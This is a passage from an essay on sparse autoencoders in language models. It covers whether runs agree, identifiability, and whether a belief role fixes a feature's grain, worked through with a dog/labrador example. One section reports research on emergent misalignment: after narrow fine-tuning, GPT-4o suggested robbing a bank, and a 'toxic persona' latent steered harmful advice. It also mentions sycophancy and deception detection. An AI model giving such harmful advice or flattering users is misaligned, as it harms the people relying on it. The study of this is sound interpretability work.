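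Some existing experiments come close to this test. Chanin and colleagues' results for "short" suggest that the method caused the split, because the network used the same direction for S whichever latent supplied it. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents have different effects, which suggests that the split came from the network. Shi and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which Braun and colleagues studied the direction along which activations varied most at one place in a network. Replacing its value with the value from another text had no effect on the output, except at the first token. An ordinary SAE nevertheless gave this direction 593 latents, while a dictionary they trained to preserve the network's output gave it two.

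## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

An SAE begins training from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. Two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors with different seeds may learn different latents. If "dog" appeared in every run and "labrador" in only one, "dog" might seem to be the network's own feature and "labrador" an accident of training.

### Matching latents from two runs

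Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Leask and colleagues used the simplest way to find counterparts, pairing each latent with the one in the other dictionary that has the highest cosine similarity to it. This can give two latents the same counterpart. Suppose the first dictionary has "dog" and "labrador", with a similarity of 0.89 as in the original Rex example, and the second has "dog" and "French text". Both latents in the first dictionary are then closest to "dog" in the second.

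One-to-one assignment gives every latent a different partner and makes the average similarity as high as possible, so "labrador" has to pair with "French text", even though their similarity is about 0. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best assignment without trying every possible one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that whether the matching was one-to-one made little difference in real dictionaries.

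The threshold matters more when the question is how finely each dictionary splits features. Studies often count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The "dog" and "labrador" latents have a similarity of 0.89, so a run that learned the broad latent and a run that learned the narrow one could count as agreeing. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test that also applies the threshold to the encoder, because the encoder determines when a latent fires.

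### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

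Some of these "orphan" latents were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite well when it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably never have seen the Supreme Court latent.

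The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for *TopK* SAEs, which zero all but the k strongest activations on each token. Leask and colleagues compared small dictionaries without the TopK rule, which helps explain why they found close matches for 94% of latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly advises researchers to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

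Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency and choose methods that achieve it. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, scored 0.80. That score is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of latents that match, so it doesn't contradict the lower figures. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.65, the average would also be about 0.80. A larger share of their own latents probably matched, because 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. But they tried various settings and kept the ones with the highest consistency. Average similarity also varied with how often a latent fired, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

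They found TopK SAEs more consistent than ones with an L1 penalty, possibly because many latents in their L1 dictionaries hardly ever fired, which lowered the average consistency. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and the studies differ in too many ways to settle which design is more consistent in general.

Separately trained SAEs can disagree even when each has found nearly all the true features. Song and colleagues made artificial data with 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two such dictionaries had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because each run used its spare latents differently. When the data had 800 features and the SAEs only 80 latents, both figures were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real network has.

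Two dictionaries can also reconstruct activations about equally well with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data. In one design, an SAE trained on 5 million activation vectors reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the SAE trained on more data. For an SAE trained on 50 million vectors, 29% did.

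### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which latents reappear and what the others are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on a token. They used the same data in the same order for all 96 and varied only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they then counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A latent with a counterpart in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

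On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. About 52% were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were spread out in between.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% and 32%, respectively.

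To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers switched off random selections of each and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in firing rates. Even so, removing stable latents worsened both measures much more than removing unstable ones, which had only a slight effect.

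Unstable latents therefore carry little of the signal on average, but averages over ordinary text can hide effects on rare subjects. A latent for labradors would hardly change the overall loss, because few texts mention labradors, yet it might carry all of the network's information about Rex's breed.

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could belong to one of many equally good descriptions of something real. The three-spoked wheel shows how the second could happen. An SAE can reconstruct any vector in the plane exactly from at most two spokes, and another run could do just as well with the same wheel turned by 60 degrees. Each spoke would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent would reappear even though both runs had found the same plane.

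Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents were concentrated in about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. The subspace of activation space was therefore reproducible, even though the individual latents in it were not.

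The researchers then tested the explanation on artificial data containing 80 features with their own directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces. The researchers had put all 100 features in the data, so a feature can be real even when its latents are unstable.

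Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. A subspace with about three-fifths of the available dimensions is also much too large to be a single belief. It may contain many smaller structures, such as curves that different training runs cover with different latents.

Stability distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed. Heap and colleagues found that description scores don't reliably distinguish the two. A latent's stability is therefore better evidence than a good description that the SAE has found something the network learned.

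How many latents are stable also depends on the design of the SAE, even for the same layer and dictionary size. (JumpReLU is a design that learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.)

| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

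Judged by stability alone, the L1 dictionary would contain many more of the network's features than the TopK dictionary, even though it explains less of the activations. Longer training didn't remove the instability, as the unstable share of TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Researchers can pool the latents from several runs and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, such dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

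### Identifiability

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines agreement precisely. A type of SAE is *nearly identifiable* if any two runs with unlimited data from the same source learn nearly the same dictionary and assign nearly the same activations to every input. The runs may still differ in the order of their latents and in whether a direction points forwards or backwards. Researchers can test whether an SAE meets this definition without knowing the true features, because the definition doesn't refer to them.

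The definition covers activations as well as dictionaries because two runs can have identical dictionaries and still describe an input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a construction that fits the labrador with the vector u + v. Suppose both runs have learned the same four latents, each of length 1:

- A points along u, so it is a "dog" latent.
- B points along v.
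- C points along 2u + v.
- D points along u + 2v.

One run can rebuild u + v from A and B, each at strength 1, and the other can rebuild it from C and D, each at about 0.75. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. An L1 penalty would favour C and D, whose strengths add up to 1.49 instead of 2, but a TopK SAE only limits how many latents are active, so it favours neither pair. Even if every run contained a "dog" latent, then, that latent could be active on Rex in some runs and inactive in others.

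To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues require the latents that the SAE uses on the data to be sufficiently different from one another. Their condition, the *approximate restricted isometry property*, applies to all the latents active on either of two inputs. Whatever strengths those latents have, the squared length of the vector they add up to must be close to the sum of their squared strengths. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two are equal if the latents are at right angles, but they differ widely if some combination of the latents nearly cancels out. For two latents, the squared length can be off by a proportion up to their cosine similarity. The original restricted isometry property applies to every possible combination of latents, which is too many to check, so the approximate version covers only combinations that occur in the data.

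Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree if their dictionaries meet this condition, their reconstructions are good and the data are varied enough. While checking the proof by computer, they later found that one assumption about the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The theorem is of little use for "dog" and "labrador". It assumes that, for each latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. If a latent along v fires only when "dog" does, this assumption fails, because any two inputs that activate the latent also share "dog". Separate latents for each breed avoid this problem, but their directions are too similar to fit the isometry condition well. With the numbers from the original example, latents for labradors and poodles would point along u + 0.5v and u + 0.5p, where p is the direction specific to poodles, and would have a cosine similarity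 of 0.8.

Nelson and colleagues also changed the TopK design in three steps. They first allowed negative strengths, then added a training penalty for breaking the isometry condition, and finally used an encoder that refines its answer over five rounds. On artificial data, the full version made two runs agree almost perfectly. The results for Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents, were mixed:

| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched latents | Overlap of active latents |
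|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the isometry penalty too | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-round encoder too | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. With 40 latents active on each token, an overlap of 0.40 means that the runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. Most of the gain came from allowing negative strengths, and the isometry penalty reversed some of it. The version with the best reconstruction had the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is mainly the training process. They also say that meeting their condition does not mean an SAE has recovered a ground truth.

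### From agreement to reality

If a network has one true set of features and two runs produce different sets of latents, at most one set can be exactly right. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the latents are right, because runs with the same training objective share its biases. For example, an L1 penalty could produce, in every run, a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors, and no test of stability would detect the error.

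Dictionary size raises the same problem. Suppose every dictionary of 1,000 latents contains "dog", and every dictionary of 100,000 instead contains "labrador" and other breeds. Each latent is stable across seeds at its own size, but comparing seeds can't show which size is right, because researchers fix the size before training and every run shares it. Choosing the size at which runs agree most wouldn't help either. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so this rule would favour small ones. A dictionary with a single latent might well learn nearly the same direction every time, but that would be no reason to think the network has only one feature.

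Runs can also agree because they started from the same point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public collection for Gemma 2 had started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of the matching probably depended on the shared seed. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case. Brzozowski and Chung traced the apparent unusual stability of a design called the archetypal SAE to the use of the same starting point in every run. When the starting points were independent, the design's special constraint gave no advantage in their experiments.

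Agreement between runs with independent seeds rules out luck as the explanation for a latent. Stability collapses in the random GPT-2, which suggests that the network's training also plays a part. But the text, the objective or the dictionary size could still be why the latent is "dog" rather than "labrador".

### Agreement between different methods

Finding the same feature with several methods is stronger evidence that the feature isn't an artefact of one method if the methods have different biases. For instance, an SAE with an L1 penalty and a Matryoshka SAE differ in how far they favour absorption, and subtracting the average activations for texts about cats from those for texts about dogs involves no sparsity penalty. If all three methods produced u, no single training objective could explain the result. The studies of seeds described above don't test this, because they compare runs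 of the same design.

Different methods can still share a limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only by reconstructing unlabelled activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every Dalmatian in the training text had spots, SAEs of every design might have a single latent for being a Dalmatian and having spots, and their agreement would not show whether the network represents the two separately.

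Evidence about how the network uses its activations would be more independent than evidence from another reconstruction method, but methods based on it may be less reproducible. Shi and colleagues report that in experiments by Braun and colleagues, dictionaries trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features from different seeds. Dictionaries that also had to preserve the activations in later layers were stable across seeds, as were ordinary dictionaries.

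Different methods may also agree on a plane but not on the directions in it. An SAE that has absorbed "dog" has latents along u and u + v, while a Matryoshka SAE may have them along u and v. Both pairs span the plane in which the activations for dogs vary. That plane contains u, v and the labrador's whole vector, so agreement on the plane doesn't rule out any of the three.

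## Whether the belief role itself can choose among the candidates

Even if two dictionaries identify the same plane in which the activations for dogs vary, "dog", "labrador" and the whole vector can all remain candidates for the belief that Rex is a dog. For a functionalist, the belief is whatever plays the belief role. If that role is demanding enough, only one candidate will fit it, however many latents a dictionary has.

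### From a concept to a belief

It isn't clear that any of these candidates is a belief. An active "dog" latent shows at most that the network is using the concept of a dog. To believe that Rex is a dog, a system needs a proposition, which can be true or false, and the right attitude to it. The system could instead want Rex to be a dog, or suppose that he is one for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a war may believe that it has happened or have it as a goal.

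Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term research aim. A thought log would list a system's most important attitudes as they change, in entries such as "judges, with credence 0.95, that Rex is a dog". (A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.) A list of the latents active at the same moment might contain only "Rex", "dog" and "food".

He sees SAEs as a possible step towards such a log because they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition. But he thinks they suit concepts better than propositions. Some latents may stand for a whole proposition, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out there being a latent for every proposition. Other latents may not stand for concepts at all. For example, one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires when the model is being sycophantic, but one can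 flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.

To represent a proposition, the network must also connect the concept to the right individual, which a list of active latents doesn't show. Chalmers describes a method that Feng and colleagues developed for simple artificial stories. One probe finds names, such as Greg, and another finds countries, such as Italy. A third pairs them by checking whether their vectors have matching values in a particular subspace, which gives the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. If language models link dogs to their names in a similar way, the belief about Rex would consist of a state for "dog" and a matching value that ties it to him. But "labrador" would need the same kind of link, so this requirement doesn't help us choose between the two concepts.

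There is some causal evidence for states that work like whole propositions. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which is the kind of effect that clauses 2 and 3 of the toy theory require. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although someone who really believed the tower was in Rome probably would have. The edited state is therefore at best a near-occupant of the belief role.

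Amplifying a single concept has a less belief-like effect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a model in which Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge latent. When asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent clearly affects what the model writes, but it is hard to identify a proposition about the bridge that the model had come to believe.

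Negation raises the same difficulty in the Rex example. A latent for dogs may well fire on "Rex is not a dog" and on "Imagine that Rex is a dog", although neither sentence is evidence that he is one. Applied strictly, clause 1 would then exclude the latent, but it would also exclude a "labrador" latent for the same reason. Each latent would be at most one part of a belief.

Behaviour may not settle which proposition a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that claims about a language model's beliefs are at best difficult to establish, and that the facts may not determine whether they are true. Suppose a model says in one conversation that Rex is a dog and in another, after a different prompt, that he is a cat. It might be lying or playing a character, or the second prompt might have changed what it believes.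 Smith and colleagues present cases in which prompts seem to change a model's beliefs. Researchers have to decide which belief a model has before they can look for the feature that plays that belief's role.

### The grain of a content and the grain of a state

Suppose the model believes both that Rex is a dog and that he is a labrador. The second belief has finer-grained content because it rules out more. The states that might carry a belief also differ in grain, since u is only part of u + 0.5v, which is only part of a vector that also records that Rex is asleep.

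A fine-grained state can carry coarse content. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment, a latent specific to the word "short" carried the general information that the word starts with S. Similarly, the "labrador" latent can carry the information that Rex is a dog.

Applying the belief role starts with choosing a proposition, such as "Rex is a dog", before looking inside the network. The role describes the causes and effects of believing that proposition, and the task is to find the state that has them. "Dog" and "labrador" are rivals only as states that might carry the belief that Rex is a dog. Their contents are compatible, because the model can believe both that Rex is a dog and that Rex is a labrador.

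Thought logging could list both beliefs without conflict. Chalmers also imagines an extended version, mechanism logging, which would record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude. Only the extended log would have to record whether the mechanism behind the entry "Rex is a dog" was u, the "labrador" latent or something larger.

### Four standards for a belief

The toy theory has only three clauses, so a richer account of belief might exclude more candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, by which a model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. They set four standards, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

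- *Accuracy*: on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- *Coherence*: the marks should fit together logically and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the marks should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the marks, in a way that suits belief, when it produces its output.

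Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Researchers tested probes that others had trained to recognise true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe may learn something that coincides with truth in its training sentences, such as whether a sentence is easy to verify online. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe's true/false labels could be consistent with one another but track what most Westerners believe.

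In Rex's case, accuracy and use don't distinguish the "dog" latent from the three breed latents taken together, because both candidates fire on the same occasions and contain u. But coherence counts against reading beliefs directly off a dictionary with absorption, because the model would seem to believe that Rex is a labrador but not that he is a dog.

Uniformity is the standard that comes closest to choosing between the candidates. It seems to favour "dog", because one direction covers every breed and the trio needs three. But Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They include it partly because researchers could do little with a representation that they had to look for in a different place each time. What satisfies the requirement depends on the methods available, and they give SAEs as an example of a tool that might change what does. If researchers had a reliable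 way of grouping breed latents, the trio could be just as uniform as the single latent.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add the requirement that a belief be defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may represent the world without having beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to match the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could turn those states into beliefs. If they are right, a model's training helps determine whether it has beliefs at all. But that training is the same for u and v, so it gives no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

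### Five candidates for one role

A constructed test shows how far the clauses go. As before, the vector for a labrador is u + 0.5v and the vector for a poodle is u + 0.5p. Let the vector for any other dog be u + 0.5o, with all the directions at right angles and of length 1. Suppose the later layers use only u to conclude that Rex is an animal and to recommend dog food, and use the rest to answer questions about his breed. The five candidates are:

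- The "dog" latent from the small dictionary. Ablating it removes u.
- The "labrador" latent from the large dictionary. Ablating it removes u + 0.5v.
- The sum of what the three breed latents contribute. Only "labrador" fires on Rex, so removing the sum also removes u + 0.5v.
- A probe direction, which a researcher finds by subtracting the average activation vector for texts without dogs from the average for texts about dogs.
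- The vector's position in the subspace that contains u and all the breed directions. Erasing the position removes everything the vector records about dogs.

The probe direction takes some arithmetic. Suppose the three kinds of dog are equally common in the researcher's texts, and the texts without dogs average zero along all these directions. The difference is then u + (v + p + o)/6. Removing this direction from Rex's vector leaves

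0.33v − 0.17p − 0.17o

All of u has gone, and so has a third of the signal for labradors.

| Candidate | Present for every dog (clause 1) | Removal stops the conclusion that Rex is an animal (clause 2) | Removal stops the dog-food advice (clause 3) | Breed survives removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" latent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Labrador" latent | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sum of the dog family | yes | yes | yes | no |
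| Probe direction | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Position in the subspace | yes | yes | yes | no |

Clauses 2 and 3 exclude none of the candidates, because they all contain u. Clause 1 excludes only "labrador", so four candidates remain. Even this exclusion depends on the threshold at which the latent fires. Without a threshold, the latent's direction reads 1.12 on a labrador and 0.89 on a poodle, so it responds to both.

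The last column comes from the common-sense idea, as in Henry's case, that a person can lose one belief and keep the others, and not from any of the clauses. This idea favours the "dog" latent most and the probe almost as much. But the table is based on a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. In a dictionary where the "labrador" latent had absorbed the "dog" latent, the "dog" latent would fail clause 1, and the probe would be the better candidate.

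The probe also depends on the researcher's choice of texts, which can determine how fine-grained the probe is, much as dictionary size can for a latent. If the texts covered fifty equally common breeds instead of three kinds of dog, erasing the probe's direction would remove only 2% of the labrador signal, and the probe would nearly tie with an ideal "dog" latent. If all the dogs were labradors, the probe's direction would be u + 0.5v, the same as the "labrador" latent's.

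The sum of the dog family can also do as well if an experimenter removes only what the three breed latents have in common, because that is u again, and the breed survives. So in this example the belief role favours one edit to the vector, the removal of u. It doesn't distinguish between the descriptions "the dog latent", "the shared part of the breed latents" and "the direction of a well-trained probe", because they all lead to practically the same edit.

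### Causes of the right size

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a principle that would narrow the choice. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. It seems wrong to say that she pecked because the triangle was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one, or because it was coloured, since she would have ignored a blue one. Red is just specific enough, and Yablo calls such a cause *proportional* to its effect.

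He defines this by what would have happened otherwise. One property screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, because Sophie would still have pecked at something red that wasn't scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself, and no more general version screens it off.

The same reasoning gives different answers for different things the model does with the information about Rex:

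| What the model does | If the text had said Rex was a poodle | If the text had said Rex was a cat | Proportional cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that Rex needs feeding | no change | no change | a state for "animal" |
| recommends dog food | no change | changes | a state for "dog" |
| says that Rex is a labrador | changes | changes | a state for "labrador" |

Proportionality therefore favours "dog" over "labrador" as the cause of the dog-food advice, and "labrador" over "dog" as the cause of the answer about breed. This improves on the clauses. It explains that the "labrador" latent, even when it fires, is a poor candidate for the belief that Rex is a dog because it contains more information than the advice depends on.

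But the principle can conflict with the role. Clause 2 requires the belief that Rex is a dog to help cause the belief that he is an animal. The model would have reached the same conclusion about a cat, so if the activation vector contains a direction shared by all animals, that direction is the proportional cause, and the belief that Rex is a dog loses an effect that common sense gives it. Yablo's account allows a partial answer. He holds that the more specific and the less specific property can both be relevant to an effect and compete only over which is *the* cause. The belief that Rex is a dog would then still be relevant to the conclusion that he is an animal, and a defender of the role could say that clause 2 requires no more than that.

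Proportionality also has a problem if any state can count as a cause. Suppose the model also recommends dog food for wolves. "Dog" is then too specific, and "dog or wolf" is better. Repeating this step eventually gives "whatever makes the model recommend dog food", which fits the effect perfectly but explains nothing. Proportionality therefore has to start from a limited list of natural candidates, and the dispute over dictionaries is about what belongs on that list.

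Someone could also object that scarlet did cause Sophie to peck, and that "because it was red" is only the more helpful explanation. Proportionality would then be a rule for explaining well. Since a good explanation depends on what the listener wants to know, the choice among candidates would again be relative to a purpose.

Whichever reading is right, the edit that distinguished the two invented dog-food networks, removing only the breed, also tests for proportionality.

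### Supervised features and latents

An early experiment compared broad and narrow states as ways to control a model's behaviour. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Ann". They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the name that occurs twice, and the order in which the two names first appear.

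They built one *supervised* feature for each value of each attribute, using labels they supplied. The feature for Ann as receiver is the average activation vector over all sentences in which Ann receives something, minus the average over all sentences. To change the receiver from Ann to Mary, they subtracted the feature for Ann and added the one for Mary. For comparison, they replaced the activations with those from a real sentence about Mary. At every place they tested in the network, the edit led to the same next word as the replacement in more than 80% of cases. This figure is less informative for the repeated name, because leaving the activations unchanged often gave the same word too.

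They then tried to make the same changes with SAE latents. For each sentence, a search procedure chose which latents to remove and which to add to bring the vector close to the target. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names, but could change the receiver's name only slightly. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, it often took edits to 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and by then the edit had often removed nearly everything the latents contributed. The web-text SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose directions were random and fixed.

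A single supervised feature for each order of the names was enough to control this attribute, which the SAEs had spread over ten or more latents. Judged by effects, the broad state is the better candidate here. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a case where a causal role determines how fine-grained the feature should be.

The supervised features had an advantage, however, because the researchers built them to match attributes that earlier work had already shown the network uses for this task. They also tried other ways of describing the sentences, including a richer set of attributes that did no better and led to approximately the same features in a different form. Makelov and colleagues accept that many fundamentally different descriptions might fit the network's computations equally well. The SAEs were early ones for a small model, and the researchers had not tuned them exhaustively.

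A state that plays a role can be missing from the dictionary, in which case the role can't select it. In one component of the network, ablating either the receiver's name or the repeated name changed the model's preference for the right name by about 0.5 logits. Yet the SAEs consistently found clear latents for many of the receivers' names and few of the repeated ones. The receivers' features were slightly longer vectors, and when the researchers shrank them, more latents for the repeated names appeared. So a small difference in vector length can keep an SAE from finding a feature that affects the model's answer.

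### Desires and personas

Clause 3 defines desire as well as belief, and the best-known evidence on states that might play a desire role comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on bad answers in one narrow area, such as health or car maintenance. The model then misbehaved in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that had learned to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

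To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on a middle layer. They worked in three steps:

1. They compared the latents' average activations before and after the extra training, on 44 test prompts, and kept the 1,000 latents that seemed most relevant.
2. They steered the original model with each of these latents in turn, and adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of its answers were incoherent.
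3. They kept the ten latents that produced the most misbehaviour, then steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with each of them.

Steering in the opposite direction reduced the misbehaviour. This is better evidence than the increase in the original model, because the researchers had selected the latents for producing that increase. The most powerful of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activation also separated every aligned model they examined from every misaligned one.

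The other nine latents differed from the "toxic persona" latent. Several fire on sarcasm, and one of those fires on sarcastic advice. Steering with the "toxic persona" latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could make it state more falsehoods. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviour, and no single latent reproduced any of the mixtures. The desire role therefore picks out different latents for different kinds of harm, and no single one as the model's desire to harm its users, as proportionality would lead one to expect.

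The ten directions were much more similar to one another than random latents are, but they were not equivalent. They may therefore share a component, as the breed latents share u. Steering with only that component would show whether one broad state causes all the misbehaviour or each kind has its own cause.

It is also doubtful that any of these latents is a desire. By clause 3, a desire leads to different actions when beliefs about the means change. If a model wants to make a user ill and comes to believe that one food is harmless and another is poisonous, it should switch from recommending the first to recommending the second. Wang and colleagues measured how often and in what ways the model misbehaved, which doesn't test for this. They interpret the "toxic persona" latent as a simulated character with consistent traits. A character has many desires and beliefs, so the latent might bring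 about a whole set of them without being any one of them. Chalmers' point that sycophancy is more like a character trait than a concept applies here too.

*Persona Features* used a single dictionary on one family of models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same approach to three smaller open models, using public SAEs that have about 131,000 latents for two of the models. It steers aligned models towards misbehaviour and misaligned models away from it, with the same 10% limit on incoherent answers. Such a comparison can show whether persona latents occur in more than one model, but not whether a persona that is one latent in a small dictionary would still be one cause after a larger dictionary had split it. Testing that requires changing the dictionary while keeping the model the same.

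### An experiment across dictionary sizes

Chanin and colleagues' letter swaps worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, but this shows only which dictionary is the better tool. To find out whether the belief role selects a grain, researchers would have to check whether candidates from dictionaries of different sizes act through the same cause. They could do so as follows:

1. Train dictionaries of several sizes on one layer of one model, for instance from 16,000 to a million latents, with several seeds and at least two training objectives for each size.
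2. In each dictionary, find the latents that fire on dogs, and estimate the direction that they have in common. Leave some breeds out at this stage.
3. In new texts, including texts about the breeds left out, remove only the common part of what these latents contribute. Then restore it and remove only the remainder. As a control, remove random directions of the same length.
4. Measure the effect on several kinds of output: whether the model still treats Rex as an animal, what food it recommends, which breed it names, and what it says about a cat in the same text.

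The texts should include sentences such as "Rex is not a dog" and "Suppose Rex were a dog". If a state has the same effects in these as in "Rex is a dog", it carries the concept of a dog but not the belief that Rex is one.

The results could point in several directions:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| At every size, the food advice depends on the common part alone and the breed on the remainder | one broad state plays the role, and larger dictionaries divide it among several latents |
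| At every size, the food advice fails if either part is missing | the role belongs to the finer states, and "dog" is a summary of them |
| The common parts point in different directions at different sizes, but removing any of them has the same effects | several states fit the role equally well |
| The effects of removing the common part change with the size, and nothing found at one size accounts for them all | the candidates do not share a cause, or the method has failed to match them |

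For the second result, researchers would again have to compare the edited vector with vectors from sentences that mention a dog but no breed, in case the advice failed only because the edit made the vector unnatural.

The third result could arise, for example, in a network that stores the information that Rex is a dog twice, along the directions u₁ and u₂, and recommends dog food only if the two readings add up to at least 1.5. If each reading is 1, removing either one lowers the total from 2 to 1 and stops the advice. One dictionary might have a latent along u₁ and another a latent along u₂. These latents would fire on the same texts, and removing either would have the same effect on the advice. Steering wouldn't distinguish them either, since adding 1.5 along either direction to a vector for a cat would produce the advice.

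Researchers who had both dictionaries could discover the two copies and might then decide that the pair occupies the role. That would restore a single answer, but only because each copy has an effect when the other is present. If the threshold were 0.5, removing one copy would change nothing, while removing both would stop the advice. Either copy would then be enough by itself, and the role would give no basis for choosing between them.

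## What follows if several candidates fit equally well

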